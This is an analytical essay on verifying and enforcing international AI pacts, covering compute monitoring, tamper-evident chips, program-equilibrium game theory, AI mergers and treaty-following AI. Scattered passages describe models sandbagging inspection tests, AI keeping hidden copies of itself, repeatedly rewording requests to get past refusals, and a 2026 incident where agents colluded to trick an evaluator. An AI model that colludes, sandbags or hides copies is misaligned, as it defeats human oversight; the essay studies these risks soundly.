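A 2026 argument about the "attacker's dilemma" holds that a secret program has to escape notice at every stage, while the other side has to notice it only once. If discovery is likely and the penalty is large compared with the gain, attacking isn't worth the risk. This reverses a common argument that attackers have the advantage because they have to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The IRA said much the same in 1984, after its bomb failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.

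The argument has roots in cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied covert adversaries, who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that some people will break them whatever the consequences. A system can deter covert adversaries without making cheating impossible, as long as it guarantees a high enough chance of catching it.

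Larger programs should be easier to catch, partly because more people know about them. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, a program with ten people has about a 90% chance of staying secret that year, and one with 200 people has only a 13% chance. AI could weaken this safeguard by doing the work of most of those people.

A superintelligence could also build where no one is monitoring, as in Herd's scenario of hidden factories underground or far from Earth. Those factories could build more factories, and by the time anyone noticed, the AI might be too powerful to punish.

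The attacker's dilemma is therefore a stronger argument when applied to states and companies than to a superintelligence, because others can see and reach their staff, factories and cities. It could still help against superintelligence if the pact banned building one, because anyone breaking the ban would have to start with ordinary chips and buildings.

### What inspectors could examine

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on computing hardware. New chips are the easiest part to track because few companies are involved in making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center.

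Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-meter container. One program for searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

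These results apply to owners who aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when owners are hiding something, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

How much this matters depends on what the pact forbids. Four of the proposals compared here set a strict limit on the computation used to train a model, from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach those limits, assuming each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

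| Training limit (operations) | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| $10^{25}$ | 1 month | 3 days |
| $10^{27}$ | 8 years | 10 months |

A hidden site could break the strictest limit within days, long before a monthly inspection. A looser limit is easier to enforce but permits more powerful models. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller sites.

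Electricity records can help detect AI training, which uses a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Inside a data center, software can recognize training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software has achieved 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates.

Inspectors could also check how a developer trained a particular model. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the training data. The inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on computers both sides trust, and check whether the results match the saved copies. This could expose a false record, but it wouldn't reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

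Tests of a finished model's behavior have a similar weakness, because a government can show inspectors one model and keep another. It could also train a model to do badly on the tests. (AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, which the next section takes up.)

None of this directly checks what weapons a country is making. Inspectors can count missiles and warships, but a drone factory may look like any other electronics plant, a vaccine laboratory can also grow dangerous germs, and cyberweapons are software, with no physical stockpile to count. A limit on training also wouldn't stop a government from designing weapons with the AI it already has, so it would work best against weapons that only a more advanced AI could invent.

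### Hardware that could vouch for itself

Governments don't want to let a rival's inspectors study their best models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a way to prove certain facts about an AI project without revealing the rest. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
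2. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record what the AI chip does.
3. The guarantee processor signs these records with a secret digital key. Outsiders can check the signature, but they can't forge it without the key.
4. The processors in a data center combine their records into a simple statement, for example that a model's training stayed below a certain limit. The exact amount stays secret.
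5. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.
6. If the parties agree, the guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It might stop the chip from working unless the owner renews a license or installs an update every few months.

A government could use this to show a rival roughly where its chips are, that it has trained no model above an agreed size on them, or that a model got a certain score on a test. It could also show that it isn't secretly using its civilian models in weapons, by showing that they run only in known civilian data centers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country with a lead in AI could even let a rival run the leading country's models on sealed chips. The rival would get some of the benefit but couldn't copy the models or remove their safeguards.

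Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists options that include designing it together and publishing the design. Alternatively, two rival groups of countries could each make a guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Both groups would watch the factories and take apart randomly chosen devices.

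Random checks are much better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one that has been tampered with when there are 1,000 such devices, but only about a 1% chance when there are ten. A secret training run would need many altered devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

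Sealed chips also can't prove that their owner has no other chips. A government could keep perfect records in its official data centers while training a forbidden model somewhere else, so others would still have to search for hidden sites.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed. The table gives the ratings for several of them.

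| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs many people and can't be continuous |
| Monitoring power use | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Recognizing training from activity data | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
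| Locating chips by how long signals take | Near-term | Strong protection against tampering needs more research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development | No method is yet both secure and efficient |
| Requiring several governments to approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

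The time these methods need is a serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that reliably limit and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. By then more countries might be able to make advanced chips, which would make the supply harder to control.

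Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to prevent tampering as long as it reveals it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This standard is sensible if a cheater needs months to exploit the altered chips. It is much less reassuring if the cheater only needs to steal one model, because the evidence may turn up after the cheater has copied it.

Estimates of what inspectors could find could be too low or too high. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical limits, and governments may refuse to let inspectors in long before those limits matter.

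### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other peaceful research. It did not provide for inspections or create an organization to carry them out. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

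The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine maker and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as biological weapons makers, so foreigners could not tell from satellite photographs what the buildings were used for.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The U.S. government was suspicious, but some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could investigate properly.

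The best evidence eventually came from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program the same year. American and Russian scientists later found that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

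Cheating was attractive because detection was unlikely and the penalty was low. Even after Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments pressed Soviet leaders in private and did not punish them openly, because they wanted the Cold War to keep winding down. Fear also played a part, since some Soviet officials believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own program and the treaty gave them no way to check.

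Biopreparat's history is evidence against the idea that large secret programs are soon discovered. It existed for about fifteen years before a senior insider told the West about it, because people in a closed state had few safe ways to talk to foreigners. There were no inspections, however, so the case doesn't show that inspections fail. Inspectors could also find AI training easier to detect than biological weapons work, because training a leading model takes large amounts of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. But once someone has trained a dangerous model, a copy is easier to hide than a tank of anthrax.

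### What to do about a cheater

In a 1961 essay, *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that catching a violation doesn't deter anyone unless the injured countries are prepared to respond. Research on AI agreements has concentrated on detection. Governments could answer a violation with trade sanctions, a ban on chip sales or the kinds of sabotage proposed in MAIM, but a country close to having a decisive weapon might ignore the sanctions and the chip ban, and treat sabotage as the start of a war.

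Another option is to use chips that need a regularly renewed license. If a country cheated, the others could refuse to renew its licenses, which would slow or stop its data centers without a missile strike. But if one government alone could switch off a rival's chips, it would have a powerful first-strike weapon. Requiring every government to agree to a shutdown would remove that danger, but the cheater or one of its allies could then block the punishment, as the Soviet Union could at the UN. A majority vote would avoid both problems only if no side controlled a majority.

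The chips most likely to be used to break the rules, such as older ones at a hidden site, would also be the least likely to need a license.

Acting quickly makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose 1% of countries are cheating, and monitoring catches 90% of cheaters but wrongly accuses 5% of honest countries. Only about 15% of accusations would be correct. Governments should therefore answer the first alarm with a closer inspection and save harsher measures for stronger evidence. With fast, offense-dominant weapons, they might not have time to inspect before they have to act. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training, so governments don't know how much to trust such an alarm.

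### Official channels in late 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

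Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be hard because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

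The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six American companies signed in September, is a domestic arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as voluntary and lists four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a single auditor for all the companies. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

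Neither arrangement is a verified arms limit. The accord covers companies' models, not governments' weapons, and the dialogue with China doesn't restrict what either country may build or give it a right to inspect the other. The incident channel could still help in a crisis. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could say so before Beijing decided that it was under attack, though Beijing might not believe it.

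## How AI systems could bind themselves, and what their pacts could achieve

Governments rely on inspections and penalties because they cannot make promises that are impossible to break later. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because its rival cannot make such a promise. Optimists about multipolar peace think advanced AI systems might be able to make one. An AI system is software, so it could in principle show a rival exactly how it will make decisions, or hand its weapons to a new system that both sides build. Its developers could also train it to refuse to break a treaty.

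If any of these methods worked reliably, a large first-strike advantage would no longer rule out peace. Powell showed that even with such an advantage, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, and they lack only a way to commit to it.

AI systems can also cheat more easily in some ways because they are software. Police can arrest a person who breaks an agreement, but an AI system could keep a copy of itself on a computer that nobody else knows about. AI systems' ability to make trustworthy promises will probably improve gradually, so they might have very destructive weapons before they can bind themselves not to use them.

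### Programs that read each other's code

In the earlier first-strike example with war costs of 0.1, each side gets 0.5 if both wait and 0.4 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0.6 and its victim gets 0.2. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, they keep the peace, and a side that switches to an aggressive program gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. But this peace is fragile, since renaming one variable in one of the programs would make both defect and start a war.

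A sturdier program looks for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in 2014, and Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which here means attacking unless it can prove that the other side will wait. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

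| | Always waits | Always attacks | Waits only with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always waits** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Always attacks** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Waits only with proof** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Nothing does better than 0.5 against the program in the last column, so neither side gains by switching if both submit it.

Two such programs would keep the peace, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs wait". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and wait, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both will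 wait, and both programs find that proof. Critch and colleagues showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough.

This matters for offense-dominant weapons because a program that reads its opponent's plans doesn't have to survive an attack to punish it. An aggressor loses the benefit of surprise as soon as the other side reads its program.

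However, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, just as in the original game. If both sides submit programs that always attack, neither can do better by switching. Being able to read each other's code makes peace possible, but the two sides still have to settle on it.

### What the other side would have to verify

A government or AI system that relied on such a program would need to know that the code it read was the code that would run, and that nobody could change it afterward. It would also need to know that the program controlled all the weapons, because a hidden copy with different instructions could control a second arsenal.

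The rival would also have to understand what it read. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of enormous numbers of learned values rather than readable rules, and nobody can prove how one will behave in every situation. A power could avoid this problem by placing a short, readable program between its AI and its weapons, so that its rival needed to check only that program. The rival would then depend on the kind of tamper-resistant hardware described in the previous section, and would still have to look for weapons that the program didn't control.

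Imperfect understanding may be enough. Suppose a side planning to attack has a probability $d$ of being found out, in which case both sides attack at once. On the payoffs above, planning an attack is worth $0.4d + 0.6(1-d)$, compared with 0.5 for peace, so a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the first to strike won 90% of the time instead of 70%, a successful surprise attack would be worth 0.8, and deterring it would take a 75% chance of discovery. The two sides therefore need to understand each other better when the first-strike advantage is larger.

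They also have to avoid false alarms. If each side has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a peaceful rival for a hostile one, the chance that at least one of them attacks is nearly 10%.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial understanding more generally. In their model, a program receives probabilities for which program it faces. This could represent an AI system that can question its rival but can't see inside it, or one that knows only which company built the rival. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs became more common. With no transparency, their model reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

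In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replaced readable programs with lists of adjustable numbers, which are closer to neural networks. Each player's behavior depends on its own numbers and on its opponent's. They calculated how strongly behavior has to depend on the opponent's numbers before players who learn selfishly start moving toward cooperation. For one class of neural players, the answer depends on how strongly a player's behavior responds to those numbers compared with its own.

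Suppose a little more cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its opponent's by 3. If the change also makes the opponent more cooperative by at least a third as much, the player recovers at least what it lost. So systems that influence each other strongly enough might learn to cooperate even if neither can prove anything about the other. But the result assumes that each player really responds to the other's inner workings, and a rival could fake that response.

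### Experiments with language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote and read programs of this kind. The first experiment tested whether the models could understand a strategy from its code. Each model saw 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

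The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones, so it wasn't simply recognizing famous strategies by their names. Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

In the second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players collect colored coins on a grid, and taking the other player's coins hurts that player more than it helps the taker. After every ten rounds, each agent could study its opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

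The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Both they and the purely selfish agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, partly because the cooperative agents wrote defenses into their programs. The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the coin game, the purely selfish agents always took over.

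Reading code mattered less than one might expect. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first set of rounds and much less afterward, when the agents could learn from earlier games. Agents facing a disarming first strike would have no such history to learn from, because the first betrayal may be decisive. An error rate of 12% would also be alarming if each error could start a war. Newer models can probably read code more accurately, but these programs were short and written in an ordinary programming language, which makes them far easier to understand than a neural network.

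Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning systems that could see each other's workings failed to cooperate. So transparency helps in some settings but doesn't reliably produce cooperation by itself.

AI agents sometimes cooperate when game theory predicts they won't. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents came from one developer, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rival systems would behave. Their cooperation also shows why Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency between AI systems as a possible danger. The knowledge that helps two systems keep the peace could also help them collude against their human supervisors.

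### Merging goals and building a joint successor

Two AI systems might also stop being rivals altogether by merging. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies deciding how to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and employees to serve the company's interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined aims.

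Suppose A would win a war against B 60% of the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 48% of the prize to A (60% of the remaining 80%) and 32% to B. If they build a successor that devotes 60% of the prize to A's goals and 40% to B's, both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any split that gives A more than 48% and less than 68%.

A merger might even be better than dividing the prize. Perhaps some way of using the resources would be 80% as good for each side as the use it would choose. A successor that used everything this way would give each side 80% of the value it would get from controlling all the resources itself.

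It would be simpler to hold a lottery in which A had a 60% chance of getting everything. But the loser would still have its weapons and could start the war anyway. A joint successor solves this problem if it takes control of the weapons. The two sides might proceed like this:

1. They agree on the successor's goals.
2. They build it at a site that both can watch.
3. They hand over their weapons, computers and factories in small steps.
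4. They shut themselves down, or keep too little to fight with.

Transferring resources in large steps can give the other side a reason to attack. Suppose A hands over half of its resources at once, before the successor can defend them. A then has 0.3 left, and B has 0.4. If each side's chance of winning matches its share of the resources the two still control, B would win 57% of the time, and an attack would be worth 0.46 to it, more than the 0.4 it gets from the merger. If A hands over only a tenth of its resources, an attack is worth 0.34 to B, so B should continue with the merger.

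The two sides also have to negotiate the merger without attacking each other. If the side that struck first would win 70% of the time, a surprise attack would be worth 0.56 of the prize to whichever side launched it. No merger could give both sides that much, because their shares would add up to 1.12 times the prize. A merger would solve the problem completely if it could happen instantly, but during a long negotiation both sides are exposed to the same first-strike advantage that the merger is supposed to remove.

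A rival that agrees to show its code might hand over a fake. Building the successor together avoids this problem because each side can watch the whole construction. However, developers can't yet reliably determine the goals of a neural network, even one they trained themselves, so the two sides might build a system that serves neither. One side might also hide an instruction that makes the successor favor that side later.

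Hidden copies are a danger here too, because if A secretly kept a copy of itself and a powerful weapon, the copy could attack after B had shut down. The successor would have to be strong enough to defeat anything that either side might have hidden. Offense-dominant weapons make this harder, because a small hidden force can do so much damage with them.

The prospect of a merger could also encourage an arms race. If A could raise its chance of winning from 60% to 70% before the talks, it could ask for another tenth of the prize. The two sides would avoid the war but might still waste a lot of resources preparing for it.

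### AI systems trained to obey a treaty

Governments that don't want to merge their AI systems could instead try to make those systems comply with the governments' agreements. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The treaty could forbid the agents to attack another country's critical networks, help with a coup, or carry out AI research too fast for people to control.

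This would help because governments increasingly act through AI agents. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that states and companies can only keep an agreement if their agents carry it out. If one side cannot show that its agents will comply, the other has good reason not to sign. Suppose two countries promise not to sabotage each other's power grids. If both have AI systems that refuse to carry out such sabotage, a leader who wanted to break the promise would need people, or a different AI, to do it.

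Rules may also be easier to check than goals. Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and arms control since 2009, made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. It is fairly easy to tell whether someone lied or stole, but much harder to tell whether their plans will make the world better. Two governments could therefore agree that their AI systems must not attack power stations, even if they agree on little else. Merging the systems would require the governments to agree on the successor's goals.

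Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest building on these methods. They mention Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI has marketed as trained on data that includes the laws of war. But training a model on these laws doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

A government could also keep rewording a forbidden request until the AI complies. If the AI refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Even then, the government could split the task into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different agent.

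A government could also remove the restriction that makes its agents follow a treaty. AISI switched off the safeguards of both Astra models for its cyber tests, and a government with full control of a model could retrain it too. The other side would have to verify that the agents in use were the restricted ones and that no unrestricted ones existed. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that such monitoring could expose secrets, and governments might not accept it. Treaty-following AI would therefore guard more easily against a disobedient or overeager agent than against a dishonest government.

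Someone also has to decide what the treaty means. A ban on "offensive cyber operations", for example, might or might not allow an AI to enter a foreign network to stop an attack in progress. Two honest systems might interpret the ban differently, and each might conclude that the other had cheated. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that AI agents could apply the existing international rules for interpreting treaties, or that a treaty could set up its own rules and a body to settle disputes. That body would have to work quickly if a cyberattack could be over in minutes.

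They would hold the government responsible for what its AI does, without giving the AI legal duties. An earlier framework for law-following AI would instead give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines critically in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Holding the government responsible seems the better choice for a pact between states, since a rival can threaten a government with penalties more easily than it can threaten software.

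### Secrets that lose their value

So far, we have assumed that both sides agree about who would win a war. If private information makes each side too confident of winning, there may again be no deal that satisfies both.

AI might help rivals agree. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each side could train its own AI to make accurate predictions and then check that the AI's answers matched its actual predictions. If the training worked, the systems should give the same answers whoever built them, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of dinosaurs. Two governments could then each consult their own system about a possible war without trusting the other's.

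That works best when both systems have the same information. If A is confident because it has found a secret flaw in B's missile controls, it can't prove that the flaw exists without showing B what to repair.

In a 2022 paper, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed conditional disclosure as a solution. A's program would reveal its secret only to a program that had already committed to using it in an agreed way. For example, B's program might commit to giving A a larger share if the flaw was real, and to leaving the flaw unrepaired until the deal was complete. They proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach an outcome that leaves no mutual gains unused, even though they began with secrets.

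Human negotiators would find this very difficult, because they can't forget what they have learned. Two AI systems could send copies of themselves to an isolated computer, let the copies examine the evidence there, allow only the agreed shares to leave, and then erase the copies. Both sides would have to be certain that the computer leaked nothing and that A hadn't invented the flaw.

If the computer unexpectedly awarded A a larger share, B would know from the result that A had a secret advantage, and could start looking for it. This matters much more if B can still withdraw and repair its systems than if the shares take effect at once.

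### Committing too early

An AI system that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the merger example, B should accept any share above 0.32 rather than fight, so A might commit itself to fighting unless it gets 0.65. If B learns of this before making its own commitment, it does best to accept 0.35. But B could instead be the first to commit itself to fighting unless it gets half, and A should then accept the other 0.5.

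If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.15 and they go to war. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem. Each side gains by committing first, so each may commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. AI systems that can bind themselves within a second might make this mistake much faster than governments do.

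One response is to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose B thinks A deserves 0.6, but A demands 0.65. If B accepts only 70% of the time and otherwise fights, A can expect slightly less than 0.6, so it gains nothing by asking for more. Small disagreements about what is fair then lead to a small chance of war instead of certain war. This works only if B is willing to fight and A believes that B is willing.

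So the ability to commit doesn't automatically favor peace. It helps most if both sides learn to recognize fair offers before they can make irrevocable threats.

### What different pacts could achieve

Pacts differ in how much power the members give up. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Pact | What it needs | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceasefire** | A division that each side prefers to attacking, and a quick way to check alarming reports | An arms buildup, or an attack after the balance of power shifts |
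| **Ban on certain weapons or on stronger AI** | A clear limit, and a good chance of finding violations early | Attacks with permitted weapons or ones that nobody foresaw |
| **Shared monitoring and defense** | Access to one another's sites, and joint control of sensors and defenses | An attack by a member that has kept its own weapons |
| **Joint governing system** | Agreement on its goals or rules, and control of the most powerful weapons | Serious mistakes in its design that nobody can later correct |

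A ceasefire requires the least of its members, but it is also the pact most vulnerable to offense-dominant weapons. It can help by reducing fear and confusion when a stable division already exists. But if a first-strike advantage makes a stable division impossible, a promise not to attack does not remove that advantage, so the members would need one of the stronger ways of binding themselves.

A ban on disarming weapons can remove the incentive to strike first. If striking first gives either side a 70% chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total value in dispute by fighting, no division of that value is stable. If the ban reduced that chance to 55%, any division that gave each side between 0.45 and 0.55 of the total would be stable. The two sides could then keep the peace without merging or reading each other's code.

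Bans have two weaknesses that offense dominance makes worse. First, Tyre's adverse selection applies, because an attacker can look for a weapon that the ban doesn't cover. Second, a small violation becomes more valuable as everyone else complies. Ten secret missiles give a rival little advantage when both sides already have a thousand, but they might be enough to win if everyone else has none.

A ban on stronger AI would cover many future weapons at once, since nobody would have the system that could invent them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. He acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) warned that punishment might come too late, because a country that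 secretly produced an intelligence explosion could withstand later sanctions.

Slowing down might be easier to agree on than stopping. In his interview with Patel, Shulman argued that spending a few years instead of a few months on the most dangerous period would be clearly worthwhile if it avoided a 10% risk of catastrophe. The extra time would also let each side see whether the other keeps its promises and respond if it doesn't, as in a repeated game. But he expects the agreement to weaken as safety improves. Once the remaining risk seems to be 1% or less, people may treat it as zero and start racing again.

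Weapons would keep changing even during a slowdown. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes a slower path on which only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Change would still be faster than people have ever experienced, so a pact's members would have to keep revising any list of banned weapons.

Shared monitoring would give them earlier warning. An article in War on the Rocks describes a jointly governed office that would compare records of chip use with inventories of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a serious violation and what the consequences would be. Article IV of a draft treaty on AI would go further by letting an international agency order a pause in a training run that showed worrying results.

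Members of a pact could offer one another benefits in return for access for inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear energy as well as inspecting nuclear sites. Maas and Olasunkanmi similarly suggest that leading AI countries could share some of the benefits of their systems.

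Joint defense could reduce the advantage of attacking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each of three powers independently finds 90 of them. If each power patches only the flaws it finds, each rival will know of roughly nine that it missed. If two of them share their discoveries, the third will know of only about one flaw that both missed. One flaw may still be enough for an attack, but an attack that needs several would probably fail.

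Some kinds of openness would make a first strike easier. A system that tracked every submarine would be excellent for detecting cheating, but an attacker could also use it to find targets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines this tension in arms control, where new technology can help with both monitoring and spying. The members might let inspectors count submarines in port while keeping their positions at sea secret. Monitoring also can't make countries want peace. The War on the Rocks article assumes that a bargain acceptable to both sides exists, and notes that verification cannot create one.

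A joint governing system could solve many of these problems, because it would control the weapons itself. It could act on a violation without waiting for its members to agree, and no member could gain much by attacking another. But a mistake in its goals could be permanent, and so could the exclusion of anyone left out of the negotiations. That might include humans, if AI systems made the pact among themselves.

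### When the strongest pact is a singleton

A governing system that no member could defy would be a singleton, so the most effective way to make peace among several powers would end the multipolar world. This partly supports the pessimists, who expect offense-dominant weapons to lead to a single authority. But they usually expect that authority to come from conquest, whereas the merger example shows why rivals might create it by agreement.

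The worse a war would be, the more A and B gain from agreeing. If war destroyed half the prize instead of a fifth, fighting would be worth only 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B. A merger would then save half the prize, and a much wider range of shares would be better for both than fighting. An unstable balance can thus be a reason to unify as well as to attack.

Which of these happens depends largely on whether the powers can build something they both trust before one of them can strike safely. Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011 that early AI systems might help. If the first ones gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and slow later development. This is less consensual than a merger, since the other powers would have little choice. They might accept it if the alternative was war, but they might also attack before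 the system was ready.

The powers might be able to avoid combining all their goals by giving a joint system just enough power to stop attacks and prevent anyone from building a rival to it. The system would otherwise leave its members alone. They would only have to agree on a few rules, which should be easier to write and check than a complete set of goals. In the merger example, the system would protect A's 60% and B's 40% without deciding what either did with its share.

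This would preserve much of what people value in a world of several powers, since the members could keep different laws and ways of life. But they would no longer be militarily independent. A system strong enough to stop every attack would also be strong enough to conquer its members, and they would have to trust its design for as long as it lasted. Keeping enough weapons to overthrow it would give them some protection against a bad system, but would also let them fight one another.

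## Agreements between humans and AI systems

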